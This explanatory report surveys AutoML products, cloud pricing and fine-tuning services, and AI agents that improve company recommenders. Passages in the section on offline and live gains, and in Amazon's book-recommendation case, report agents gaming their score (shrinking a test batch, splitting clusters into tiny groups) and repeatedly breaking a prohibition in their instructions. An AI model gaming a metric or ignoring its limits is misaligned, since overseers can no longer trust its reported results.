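| Strategy | Error on dataset 1 | Error on dataset 2 | Error on dataset 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 12 | 11 | 28 | 51 |
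| C | 25 | 25 | 8 | 58 |

Strategy C is the worst of the three on its own, but A and C make the best pair because they have the lowest total, 10 + 10 + 8 = 28. A and B total 48 because they fail on the same dataset. Amazon wants at least one of the ten pipelines to suit any table a customer brings, so variety matters more than average quality. The approach depends on customers' tables resembling the ones Amazon tested, and Das and colleagues concede that public datasets tend to be too clean.

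Autopilot also divides the 250 training runs among the pipelines. It starts with five configurations for each, then usually gives the next run to the pipeline with the best score so far. Occasionally it picks a pipeline at random instead, in case an early high score was due to chance. In Amazon's tests, five random configurations per pipeline were enough to identify the best pipeline on more than half of the datasets, and one of the best three on about 80%.

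The editable code is useful because some guesses in the second step are wrong. Das and colleagues reproduce a script that Autopilot wrote for a phone company's customer records. The script treats the area code as a quantity, as if 415 were a larger amount than 408, and the phone number as text. Anyone familiar with phone numbers would make the area code a category and delete the phone number. These mistakes may do little harm to a model built from decision trees, and someone with the script can fix them quickly.

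Splitting the rows at random is riskier. If the shop's table has rows from several dates, it needs a split by date, because a random split can make every model in the ranking look better than it is. The shop would have to know about this problem already to avoid it.

### How well Autopilot did

Das and colleagues tested Autopilot on 176 datasets, mostly public, ranging from a thousand rows to five million. They compared it with two versions of the free tool Auto-sklearn and with a single run of XGBoost, which used fixed settings and data preparation similar to Autopilot's. One version of Auto-sklearn started from settings that had worked on other datasets and combined several models into an ensemble, while the other did neither. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

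| | Autopilot | Auto-sklearn, full version | Auto-sklearn, basic version | XGBoost, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets finished, of 176 | 164 | 145 | 131 | 176 |
| Of those, at least as accurate as XGBoost | 129 | 132 | 97 | n/a |
| Average change in error against XGBoost | −10.8% | −15.2% | −7.9% | n/a |
| Average running time | 3.4 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours | 20 seconds |
| Time to predict 100 rows | 98 ms | 939 ms | 76 ms | 39 ms |

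Autopilot's clearest advantage was reliability. It failed on 12 datasets, while the full version of Auto-sklearn failed on 31. That matters a great deal to a customer who can't diagnose a crash. Auto-sklearn was more accurate on average on the datasets it finished, but the accuracy gap is uncertain because the margins of error overlap and the averages cover different sets of datasets.

The ensembles that helped Auto-sklearn also made its predictions almost ten times slower than those of Amazon's Autopilot, which didn't use ensembles at the time. Leaving them out was probably the wrong choice for a shop that scores its customers once a week, but it may be the right one for a bank that has to approve a card payment while the customer waits.

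The comparison with XGBoost is weaker evidence for automated machine learning. Autopilot's average error reduction of 10.8% would turn an error rate of 10% into about 8.9%. That is worth having, but it took several hours, and XGBoost's 20-second run was more accurate on 35 of the 164 datasets that Autopilot finished. The running times are also a poor measure of computation, because Amazon could train several models at once on separate machines and Auto-sklearn seems to have used up a ten-hour allowance.

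All of this comes from a paper by Amazon staff about their own product. The paper includes results that count against the product, which makes the rest more believable. The staff did not test other companies' products or human data scientists.

### Code or an endpoint

Das and colleagues call Autopilot a "white box" because customers can read and change what it produces. The alternative is a service that returns only an endpoint, which is a network address. The customer's software sends it the details of a case and gets back a prediction. The customer has nothing to maintain, but can't see how the service treated the area code and has to keep paying for as long as the software needs predictions.

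The paper lists Google's AutoML Tables, Microsoft's Azure ML and the products of DataRobot and H2O.ai as commercial rivals. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell automated machine learning alongside their other cloud services, while DataRobot and H2O.ai are independent companies that specialise in it. H2O.ai also offers a free tool, H2O AutoML, which tunes models by random search and then trains another model to combine their results, a method known as stacking. Data scientists often use it on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions, which fits the earlier finding that random search is hard to beat.

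The contrast between white boxes and endpoints has blurred since 2020. A Google Cloud forecasting product lets customers control each step of the pipeline, including how to split the data and whether to combine models. By contrast, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began moving Autopilot's interface in November 2023 into SageMaker Canvas, a product for people who don't write code, according to its *SageMaker Autopilot*. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Canvas* lists predicting customer churn first among the product's suggested uses. Programmers can still call Autopilot from their own code, according to AWS's *Automated ML, no-code, or low-code*.

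### What the customer pays for

Google charges for training a model, keeping it available and making predictions with it. By the rates in Google Cloud's *Gemini platform pricing*, eight billed hours of training for an image classifier cost about $28. Keeping the classifier at an endpoint costs $1.375 an hour, even if nobody uses it:

$1.375 × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ $12,000 a year

A customer who needs predictions only occasionally can take the model down and run them in batches at $2.22 an hour. This lowers the cost considerably, but someone who has never run a server could easily miss it. Committing to spend for three years reduces these prices by 20%.

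Training on tables costs more, at about $21 an hour. For forecasts, Google also charges by the prediction, starting at $0.20 per thousand data points. If the shop forecasts daily sales of 1,000 products for the coming week, it pays $1.40 for 7,000 points. Google doesn't charge for failed training unless the customer cancelled it.

People who write their own training code pay for machines by the hour. An Nvidia H100, a graphics processor that many companies use to train large models, costs $9.80 an hour on Google's service, plus an hourly management fee of $1.47. That fee, 15% of the hardware price, is roughly what Google charges to look after the machines when the customer makes all the modelling choices.

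With Amazon's tuning service, a longer search means a larger bill, so stopping poor runs early saves the customer money as well as time.

### The turn to foundation models

Google's early AutoML products for text and images trained a separate model for each customer. A foundation model can often do the same job without further training. For example, to sort customers' emails into complaints, questions and orders with AutoML Text, a shop had to collect and label example emails and then train a classifier. With a model such as Gemini, it can describe the three groups in a few sentences and paste in the email. If the results are poor, it can add examples to the instructions or fine-tune the model.

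Google has pushed customers in this direction by closing the older products, as Google Cloud's list of retired features shows:

| Product | Shut down | Where Google sent customers |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML Tables, older version | July 2024 | The version in Vertex AI |
| AutoML Vision, older version | July 2024 | The version in Vertex AI |
| AutoML Natural Language, older version | August 2024 | The version in Vertex AI |
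| AutoML Text in Vertex AI | June 2025 | Gemini prompts and tuning |
| AutoML Video in Vertex AI | July 2025 | Fine-tuning Gemini on video |

Vertex AI was Google's cloud platform for machine learning, so the closures in 2024 mostly moved customers to newer versions of the same products, while the closures in 2025 ended the products. Customers who classified text had especially little time between closures. Their models on the old system stopped working on 30 May 2024, and by 15 September they could no longer train or update models on the new one either.

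On 22 April 2026, Google also renamed the platform, making Vertex AI part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, a set of tools mainly for building AI agents. The table of new names in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) still includes AutoML for video, nearly nine months after that product closed. By October 2026, the web address where Google once advertised AutoML led to Google Cloud's *Gemini platform*, a page about building agents that does not list AutoML among the ways to make a model.

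Amazon has made smaller cuts than Google. It closed Fraud Detector, a service for spotting fraudulent transactions, to new customers in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). In April 2026 it did the same with some features of Comprehend, which analyses text, and Rekognition, which analyses images (AWS, 2026). Existing customers can keep using all of these, and AWS was still advertising Autopilot in August 2026, so these cuts are much weaker evidence of a turn away from packaged models than Google's closures.

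### Why tables and images remain

Google still offers AutoML on its cloud platform for tables and images, according to Google Cloud's *AutoML training overview*. It can classify, predict numbers and forecast from tables, and it can classify images and find objects in them. Google hasn't explained why it kept these products but dropped the ones for text and video.

A foundation model's training on millions of complaints helps it handle the shop's own, but its general knowledge helps much less with a row of figures. Whether 40 days without a purchase means that a customer has left depends on how often this shop's customers usually come, and a model has to learn that from the shop's records. For this or a similar reason, XGBoost beat a pre-trained model on the supermarket-style data that Saif and colleagues used. Tree models are also very cheap to run, as Amazon's test of untuned XGBoost showed,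 whereas sending each row to a large language model would be expensive.

This explanation fits image models less well, because foundation models already recognise objects in photographs well. Customers may still want their own image models because these can respond faster and run on local devices. Google lists a price of $18 per hour for training a type of image model that customers can run on their own devices. A camera that checks parts on a production line has to produce results immediately, and a small network inside the camera can do this without a connection to a data centre.

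The remaining products are also losing some of their supporting tools. In March 2027, Google will switch off Explainable AI, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Google recommends the free tools SHAP and LIME as alternatives.

### Paying someone else to train a foundation model

When instructions alone don't get good enough results from a foundation model, a customer can pay to have it fine-tuned. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies example requests with good answers, and training adjusts the model to make those answers more likely. A shop, for example, might supply a few hundred complaints with the replies its best employee wrote. Google made supervised fine-tuning available for two of its cheaper models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May and June 2026.

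Reinforcement learning fine-tuning works without example answers. The customer writes code that scores answers, called a reward function, or has another AI model score them. The model being tuned then generates answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. Google introduced it for Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026 and in September added a web page where customers can test the reward function on sample requests before they start tuning.

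That test is worth doing because the reward is a proxy metric, with the same weakness as the validation scores in ordinary AutoML. If the shop's function only checks that a reply states the correct refund, a reply of just "€14.50" gets full marks, and training will push the model towards replies like it.

Google's customers control the examples, the reward and some of the settings, while Google keeps the model's weights and decides where training and serving take place. It trains the tuned Flash models at only two of its locations and serves them only from the United States and the European Union. Google also decides when to withdraw a base model, as it did with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026. Customers can't keep running a tuned version after that, because only Google has the weights. OpenAI offered similar terms when it opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Customers uploaded examples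 and got access to a private version of the model, but they could not download it.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model for every customer would be expensive. A common way around this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, with d rows and d columns, the tuned model uses

W + B × A

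where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the original grid has about 16.8 million weights and the correction has 131,072, which is less than 1% as many. A provider can keep one copy of the large model in memory and add each customer's correction when it is needed.

Tinker, which the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, uses LoRA in this way but leaves more of the work to the customer. Customers choose the data and the training method, and write their own training program on an ordinary computer. Tinker runs each training step the program calls for on Thinking Machines Lab's processors. At launch it worked with open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and customers could download the trained weights and run them elsewhere. Tinker handles the work of running many processors together,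 but the customer still needs someone who understands how to train a model. Cloud AutoML, by contrast, also took over the modelling choices.

Amazon's Nova Forge lets customers step in earlier. It gives them early checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, and they continue the training with their own data, according to AWS News' *Transform AI development with new Amazon SageMaker AI model customization* (2026). Starting earlier probably helps because heavy training on new material can damage what a finished model has learned, such as how to follow instructions. Material added earlier can become part of the model before it learns those skills. A customer needs a lot of its own data for this to be worthwhile, so it is more useful to a large bank or drug company than to the shop.

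Amazon has also begun to automate the choice between these training methods. AWS News describes a service in which the customer explains the goal in ordinary language and an AI agent guides the rest of the process. The methods include supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Amazon provides computing hardware as the job needs it, so the customer no longer has to choose it.

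## How do companies use AI agents to improve their own models?

Google, Meta and Amazon have begun to run ML engineering agents on their recommenders, the models that choose which videos, adverts, books or search suggestions each person sees. Recommenders suit this work because the companies have huge logs of what people clicked on, a computer can score a new version against those logs, and a gain of a tenth of a percent is worth having when a model serves a billion requests a day. The agents run on language models such as Claude and Gemini, which this work does not change.

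### From a menu to free-form code

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a short program that reduces the idea to its essentials. Karpathy (2026) describes a loop that can run overnight on one graphics processor:

1. A language model reads the training code of a small chatbot and a file of instructions that a person has written.
2. It edits the code.
3. The program trains the chatbot for five minutes and scores it.
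4. If the score has improved, the program keeps the edit. If not, it throws the edit away, and the loop starts again.

Karpathy let the agent run for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

The steps resemble Zoph and Le's architecture search, but their controller had to choose each layer from 64 options that people had listed. A language model can write anything the programming language allows. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, give an example from YouTube. Part of the video-ranking network passed its inputs through two layers in a row. The agent kept the first layer and replaced the second with two parallel branches, whose outputs it multiplied:

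output = value(x) × gate(x)

The gate's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the network can learn when to suppress parts of the signal. A search over layer sizes could not have found this design unless someone had already included multiplication among the search's options. The idea was not new. Wang and colleagues point out that it resembles a published technique called gated linear units.

Agents are a poor way to tune a fixed list of settings. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) used autoresearch as a test bed and gave every method the same computing budget. With a fixed list, classical search algorithms consistently beat the language models, which had trouble keeping track of earlier trials. Letting the models edit the code narrowed the gap but did not close it. The best result came from a hybrid in which a language model proposed some of the trials. Stronger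 models have come out since, so the ranking may have changed, but the main reason to use agents is that they can try changes nobody thought to list.

### YouTube's fast loop and slow loop

Wang and colleagues describe YouTube's task as a nested problem, like hyperparameter tuning but with a harder outer level. The inner problem is ordinary training. The outer problem is to set everything an engineer could change about the model so that the trained model, once live, satisfies users as much as possible within limits on cost.

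Φ includes the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and the reward, a formula that defines a good recommendation. Measuring satisfaction takes days or weeks and exposes real users to the new model, so YouTube first screens candidates on logged data and tests only the best ones live.

An offline agent runs the fast loop. Every five minutes, it proposes changes, starts training runs and scores the finished ones. Its work is split into three roles, for the optimiser, the architecture and the reward, because a single agent with the whole codebase in its prompt began to make things up at around 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each role edits about ten lines of a model definition that is about a thousand lines long.

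The agent in the reward role can't use loss to compare rewards, because a model that predicts only clicks has an easier task, and so a lower loss, than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction. Instead, the agent checks how well the model's predictions match the videos people watched for a long time. It can also query the logs for ideas, for example to find out whether people spend longer on videos that others have shared.

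An online agent runs the slow loop once a day. It ranks the candidates, trains the best few, tests each on a share of live traffic and stops testing any that fall in the ranking. Both agents use an experiment journal that lists every configuration with its offline score and any live results. This lets the offline agent avoid the kinds of changes that looked good on logged data but failed with users. Engineers provide the initial research idea and review the live results.

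Wang and colleagues report nine launches with 95% confidence intervals, but they don't name the measures. The first seven launches were on one part of YouTube and the last two were on another.

| Change | Effect across YouTube | Effect on that part of YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Different optimiser (RMSprop) | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training made 4 times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
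| Training made another 2 times faster | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gated layer | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined version of the gate | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Tuned reward settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| Different optimiser (FTRL) | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
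| Different architecture (Wide & Deep) | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

Six of the nine launches clearly raised the site-wide measure. Two of the other three were meant to save computation, and together they made training eight times faster without measurable harm. The agent took two weeks to tune the reward settings so that both measures improved at once, which engineers had tried to do for several months without success.

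The gains are tiny, which is typical for a mature system. On average, the agents' launches beat 64% of the engineers' launches from the previous six months on the site-wide measure and 73% on the local one. Some of that advantage may come from running more experiments. The agents ran about 100 a week, while engineers ran roughly one to ten.

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system to see which mattered. Each version tried 70 ideas for the optimiser, and they repeated the test six times. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the full system averaged −0.84. The average worsened to 0.85 when the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 1.05 when the record of past experiments was hidden. Both differences are well outside the margins of error. The evidence is weak that it matters to tell the model it is an expert engineer, although Wang and colleagues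 also call this critical. Without that instruction the average was −0.52, with an interval from −1.43 to 0.38, which easily includes the full system's result.

### A month of experiments on Meta's search suggestions

The fullest account of a single campaign comes from Meta. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, set agents to work on the model that ranks search suggestions when someone has tapped the search bar but not yet typed anything. Each round went like this:

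1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ideas in the ranking model's code and in outside research papers.
2. A second call to Claude picked seven changes, and seven parallel calls wrote the code, one change each.
3. Each changed version trained on 64 graphics processors, alongside a comparison run that measured random variation. A run usually took about three and a half hours, including waiting time.
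4. The program scored every version on the same held-back data, accepted those that beat the comparison run by a set margin, and added the rest to a list of failures.

The campaign lasted 31 days and 131 rounds. It completed runs for 1,097 candidates and accepted 325 (29.6%). Another 2,798 attempts failed or had to restart, nearly always because of faults in the computing infrastructure. Meta used about 360,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of 480 processors running continuously for the month. Zoph and Le's 2016 search took about 540,000 GPU-hours by the highest published figure, though on much slower chips.

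The proxy metric combined two errors, one for predicting clicks and one for predicting what people did after clicking:

score = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × later-action error

Both errors are normalised entropies, meaning the model's loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average rate. A score of 1 is no better than that guess, and lower is better. The starting model scored 0.3 × 0.7056 + 0.7 × 0.6421 ≈ 0.661. The engineers chose the weights based on past launches, in which better predictions of later actions had correlated more closely with better live results than better predictions of clicks had. An earlier version of the system used a score based on clicks alone, which gave too much credit for suggestions where it was obvious what the user wanted. Improvements in that score often failed to carry over to live use.

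Two training runs of the same model never score exactly the same, so the program accepted a change only if it beat the comparison run by at least 0.0005. Li, Liang and Raj set this threshold at the average difference they saw in past runs that measured random variation. This is a low threshold, because if the figure is the average gap between two identical runs and the gaps follow a bell curve, a change with no effect would pass about one time in five.

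Another calculation suggests that many of the accepted changes did little. If all 325 had improved the score by at least 0.0005 and their effects had added up, the total gain would have been at least 0.16. The score actually improved by 0.022, from 0.661 to 0.639. Some accepted changes probably overlapped with others or never reached the final model, and some probably scored well by luck. Li, Liang and Raj tell readers to treat the 325 acceptances as search decisions.

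The earlier version put the whole history of experiments into the prompt, and about a third of the agent's edits were malformed. The new version supplied a few recent successes and a short list of failed changes, with the damage each had done, to stop the agent from repeating them. It also allowed only one coherent change per candidate and enforced a strict output format. The share of malformed edits fell to 0.8%.

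Engineers made most of the decisions that shaped the campaign, though they did not approve individual experiments. They designed the score and could add ideas when progress stalled. They could also rule out whole directions, as they had in the earlier version after the agent tried eight optimiser changes in a row without success. They reviewed the final model, ran the live test and decided to launch.

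In the live test, lasting just over a week, people who got the new model searched 0.23% more, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.38%. The new model also made the page slower to appear, but the paper doesn't report by how much. The agent's score didn't include speed, so it didn't penalize slow designs. Meta's engineers judged that the extra searches were worth the delay.

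Li, Liang and Raj point out that the acceptance rate had nearly doubled from 15.6% in the earlier version, which accepted 10 of 64 changes to the same model. The comparison was not controlled, because the score and the search budget had also changed, and a higher acceptance rate may partly reflect an easier test. They also argue that the design of the loop matters as much as the strength of the language model, but they never tried a different language model. More computation would probably not have helped, because the agent found its best version well before the campaign ended.

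### Many models and longer runs

Meta also has dozens of models for ranking adverts, and its engineers rarely have time to work on most of them. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes a technique that has worked on one model and tries it on similar ones. An engineer has to approve each stage. On one experimental model, the agent reduced the offline prediction error by 2.56%. The paper reports that the system multiplied the number of experiments each engineer completed, but it doesn't give the size of the increase or any live results.

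Another Meta system deals with training runs that last for days. In *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on several ideas in parallel and recorded every technical failure and its fix in a playbook for each model. Over the first 20 or so experiments on one model, repairs fell from 4.0 to 1.3 per experiment. The failures returned when the model moved to a new base version, but repairs fell to 0.5 per experiment once the new fixes were in the playbook. Six earlier improvements in a row also stopped working on the new version, according to the agent because that version already captured the same information. *Auto-RecSys* has no live results either.

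### Twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations

Amazon's book-recommendation team built directly on Karpathy's program. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on twelve weeks of work and more than 220 experiments with two systems.

The first system gives each book a list of 128 numbers so that books with the same buyers are close together. Its score, Recall@6, measures how often the six closest books include a customer's next purchase. Engineers had worked on the system for four weeks before the agents started.

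| Set-up | Best Recall@6 |
|---|---|
| Engineers' version | 3.79% |
| Agent that could change only settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| Agent that could rewrite the whole training program | 4.17% |
| As above, plus an agent that repaired the code before each run | 5.48% |
| As above, plus an agent that suggested a new direction when progress stalled | 6.90% |

The agent beat the engineers only when it could rewrite the program, which fits the argument for free-form code. But the team introduced these set-ups one after another, so the later ones may have done better partly because they followed more experiments. The 6.90% also comes from the best of 11 test dates. The average was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the engineers' score.

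The agent also fixed a problem it hadn't been asked to fix. About 83% of the books had no list of numbers, because the data included no purchases of them together with another book. During an experiment on something else, the agent proposed calculating the numbers for these books from their text, and the next version covered all of them.

The second system sorts books into nested groups and scores them by how similar the books in each group are. The agent raised the score from 0.348 to 0.735, but it also found that it could raise the score just by making more and smaller groups, many with only one book. Engineers added limits and two more targets. None of the 15 runs met all three targets, so the team concluded that the targets conflict and designed a fix outside the model.

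Chandran and colleagues describe several other recurring failures. The agent tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, although its instructions prohibited this because it caused overfitting. It lost 11 experiments in a row because the scoring step kept exceeding a ten-minute limit. It also ignored how much computing time an experiment would take, and would start a 15-hour run on several processors as readily as a half-hour test.

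Checking is more worthwhile when a failed experiment wastes more computing time. On the first system, where one experiment took 9 to 19 hours, the repair agent caught 14 bugs the first time the team used it. One bug would have left seven of eight processors idle for more than ten hours. On the second system, where experiments took less than an hour, the team lost less by letting them fail and undoing the change.

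### Why offline gains shrink in live use

Gains are usually much smaller in live tests than in offline scores. For example, in Google's *RecEvolve* paper, Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve a model that picks a shortlist of items for other models to rank. In about two days, the agents completed 41 experiments and raised the main offline score by 19.9%, but user satisfaction rose by 3.77% in live use.

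| System | Offline result | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's shortlist model (Pan and colleagues) | Ranking score up 19.9% | User satisfaction up 3.77% |
| Meta's search suggestions (Li, Liang and Raj) | Weighted error down 3.4% | Searches up 0.23% |
| Meta's advert ranking (Gao and colleagues) | Error down 2.56% on one model | None reported |
| Amazon's book recommendations (Chandran and colleagues) | Recall up from 3.79% to an average of 6.18% | Pilot under way |

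The two columns use different units, so their ratio is not a general conversion rate between offline and live gains. But a large offline gain doesn't guarantee a large live one. One reason is that the logs only record how people responded to what the old model showed them, not whether they would have liked the different suggestions a new model would have made. *AgentX* (2026), which describes a similar system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, calls the imperfect match between offline and live results a distinctive challenge of building recommenders.

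Agents can widen the gap between a model's score and its quality, because they will take any route to a higher score. Google's shortlist model learns by picking the right item out of a batch, with the other items serving as wrong answers. In a separate session, the agent cut the batch from about 8,000 items to 1,000. The score went up because the test had become easier, like a multiple-choice exam with fewer options, but the model was no better. Engineers noticed this and reversed the change.

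Even an accurately measured score can mislead over a long series of experiments. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, reviewed 1,586 experiments that agents ran on recommenders at NetEase, a Chinese games company. Their system could accept a change after a single run above a fixed threshold, and its check for random noise was switched off. Each accepted change became part of the model that later experiments had to beat. A chart of the best score so far can only go up, so a series of lucky results looks just like steady progress. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet" and recommend repeating a run before letting it change the baseline, but they can't tell how much of their own progress was luck. Meta gets some protection by training a fresh comparison run in every round, although its low threshold still lets worthless changes through.

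Live tests are the best defence against all of these problems because the users are new, the company assigns them at random, and the agent has had no chance to fit its changes to their behaviour. Nine of NetEase's candidates went through live tests and a launch review with positive results, but Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error and could not trace the nine to particular offline experiments.

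### Tuning or invention?

The companies emphasise cases in which an agent came up with something their engineers had not tried, but a university study suggests that such cases are rare. In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents six published recommenders to improve, with 12 hours and one graphics processor per attempt. They combined three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) with three agent programs, which gave seven workable pairings. The agents could not see the test answers or use the internet.

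The agents beat the original recommender in 35 of the 42 combinations of task and agent, with an average gain of 16.1%. The gains were much larger on newer kinds of recommender (29.2%) than on models that predict clicks (3.1%), whose methods people have refined for years and whose scores are closer to their ceiling. The company systems are also mature, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much agents can improve them.

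Tian and colleagues then had a language model sort the agents' 4,425 experiments by type:

| Type of change | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Combining several models (ensembles) | 59.0% |
| Adjusting existing settings | 26.2% |
| Changing the training procedure | 6.6% |
| New input features | 4.2% |
| New architecture | 3.1% |
| New training objective | 1.0% |

The paper classes the first three types, which make up 91.7% of the total, as engineering refinements, and concludes that most of the agents' gains come from them. However, the table counts attempts, not the size of the gains. An agent can try combining finished models dozens of times in the time it takes to train one new architecture. The test also had no penalty for slow predictions, like those of Auto-sklearn's ensembles, so it makes ensembles look more useful to a company than they are.

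In one run, a better learning-rate schedule improved a recommender's validation score by 3.4%, while giving the model information about each item's content improved it by 6.6%. Across all tasks, the final versions that a panel of language models rated as more novel tended to have larger gains. That correlation may partly reflect differences between the tasks, since some left far more room for improvement than others.

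To find out what was holding the agents back, Tian and colleagues gave one of them a library of ideas from research papers and winning competition entries. Its scores rose by 14.2% on average compared with its ordinary runs. Asking the agent to brainstorm eight ideas of its own and choose the best two or three made little difference. They conclude that agents can carry out good ideas but rarely come up with them. But this test used only DeepSeek V4 Flash, and nearly half of the average gain came from one of the six tasks. The agents in Meta's search campaign may have been less limited by a lack of ideas, because they could look up papers.

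The company papers partly support the same conclusion. In Meta's search campaign, the two changes that helped most adjusted how training treats cases where the user did nothing. The third added a type of gate to the network that the team had not tried before but other researchers had already published. At Google, the agents got their best result in experiment 40, and later rounds made only small adjustments that worsened the model. At Amazon, the agent working on the first system stalled until another agent identified the model's inputs as the problem. These agents did go beyond a fixed menu, but mostly by applying known techniques that nobody had yet tried on that model. That can still be valuable to a company with dozens of neglected models.

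### Evidence from the companies themselves

Apart from the university study and the test of classical search algorithms, nearly all of this evidence comes from employees writing about their own company's systems. Outsiders can't rerun the experiments because they don't have access to the models, logs or users. The companies also choose what to publish, and they would probably never publish a paper about a month-long campaign that found nothing.

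The results are more believable where a company reports a randomised live test with a margin of error, as YouTube and Meta's search team did. Several papers are also more believable because they include details that count against the systems, such as Meta's slower pages and Google's shrunken batches. Separate teams using different language models also ran into the same problems, which lends the reports further support. Agents at both Amazon and Google kept returning to ideas that had already failed, and inflated their scores without improving the model.

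The claims about productivity are much weaker. Meta's advert team gives no numbers, and YouTube's figure of zero engineering hours per experiment excludes the work of building and maintaining the system. None of the papers reports what engineers could have achieved with the same computing budget. Amazon's engineers spent four weeks on their version of the book system, while the agents had about ten weeks and more than 60 training runs to beat it. That many extra experiments would probably have produced part of the improvement no matter who proposed them.

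## Can people without machine-learning training build good models with these tools?

When Google launched Cloud AutoML in 2018, it promised to open machine learning to every business. Technology companies often call this "democratising AI", but they use the phrase for different things. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings:

- Wider use: more people can use AI products, such as chatbots.
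- Wider development: more people can help design and build AI.
- Shared profits: more people benefit from the money AI companies make, for example through taxes or donations.
- Shared governance: more people have a say in how companies and governments build, use and restrict AI.

A company can deliver one of these without the others. A shop that trains a model on a cloud platform takes part in development, but it has no say in how the platform works, and most of the profit may go to the platform's owner. The aims can also conflict, for instance if the public wants to restrict a dangerous kind of model that many developers want to build. Seger and colleagues therefore don't treat wider access as good in itself.

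No-code tools from Microsoft, Google, H2O and Amazon are one proposed way to let more people develop AI. This will work only if the models are about as accurate as a specialist's and people without training can tell whether a model's score can be trusted. There is now strong evidence that the tools are accurate enough on clean tables of data, but very little that beginners can judge the scores.

### Accuracy on clean tables

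*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a leaderboard built from 51 datasets, is the main public comparison of machine-learning methods for data in tables. Erickson and colleagues trained most models with default settings and with 200 random configurations, then combined the results into ensembles. For many models, their designers helped choose which settings to search. A system that ranks high on TabArena has therefore outperformed carefully tuned models.

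The leaderboard also includes AutoGluon, a free AutoML tool that trains several types of model and combines them. In this comparison, it did so within four hours. Erickson and colleagues chose it to represent what a practitioner can easily achieve. Three of them help develop AutoGluon and others have designed rival models, but they publish their code and results.

TabArena rates systems with Elo scores, which come from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that the higher-rated system should win:

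expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees, gets a rating of 1,000 with its default settings. The other ratings below come from *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues at Google, 2026), and the last column shows the formula's results for them.

| System | Rating | Expected wins against AutoGluon 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 2% |
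| AutoGluon 1.5, four hours | 1,668 | n/a |
| TabFM, default settings | 1,785 | 66% |
| TabFM with a coding agent, best version | 2,013 | 88% |

On the 38 classification datasets, AutoGluon 1.5 was also about 230 points ahead of the best conventional neural network, even though that network had tuned settings and an ensemble. By the formula, AutoGluon should beat it about four times in five. A beginner who can run AutoGluon would usually get a more accurate model from a clean table than a specialist who picked one good method and tuned it well.

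TabFM is a foundation model for tables that Google trained on artificial tables. It makes predictions by processing a customer's labelled rows alongside the new ones, with no further training, so the customer doesn't have to search for hyperparameters. Such models improved quickly in 2026. In February, *TabICLv2* (2026) reported that AutoGluon 1.5 had a better average rank (3.88) than the paper's own new foundation model (4.82). By September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that the company's latest model scored 130 points higher than AutoGluon 1.6 and took a fifth of the time. Everything in the top ten at that point was either a foundation model with default settings or an AutoML system.

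These results don't necessarily contradict the supermarket-style test in which XGBoost beat a pre-trained model, because that model was designed for time series.

The coding agent in the table's last row does some of the work that specialists expected to keep. TabFM ignores column names, so Fu and colleagues had an agent read them and write code to prepare the data. One dataset records the noise from wing sections in a wind tunnel. From column names such as "frequency" and "free-stream-velocity", the agent worked out that it should add the Strouhal number, which engineers use to compare flows of different sizes and speeds:

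Strouhal number = frequency × thickness / air speed

With this and a few similar columns, the prediction error fell by 17%, from 1.073 to 0.888. The datasets are public, so the language model's training data may have included discussions of them, which could have helped the agent. It would not have that advantage with a shop's private records. Each search took at most six hours on one H100 processor, which would cost about $68 at Google's listed prices, not including the language model.

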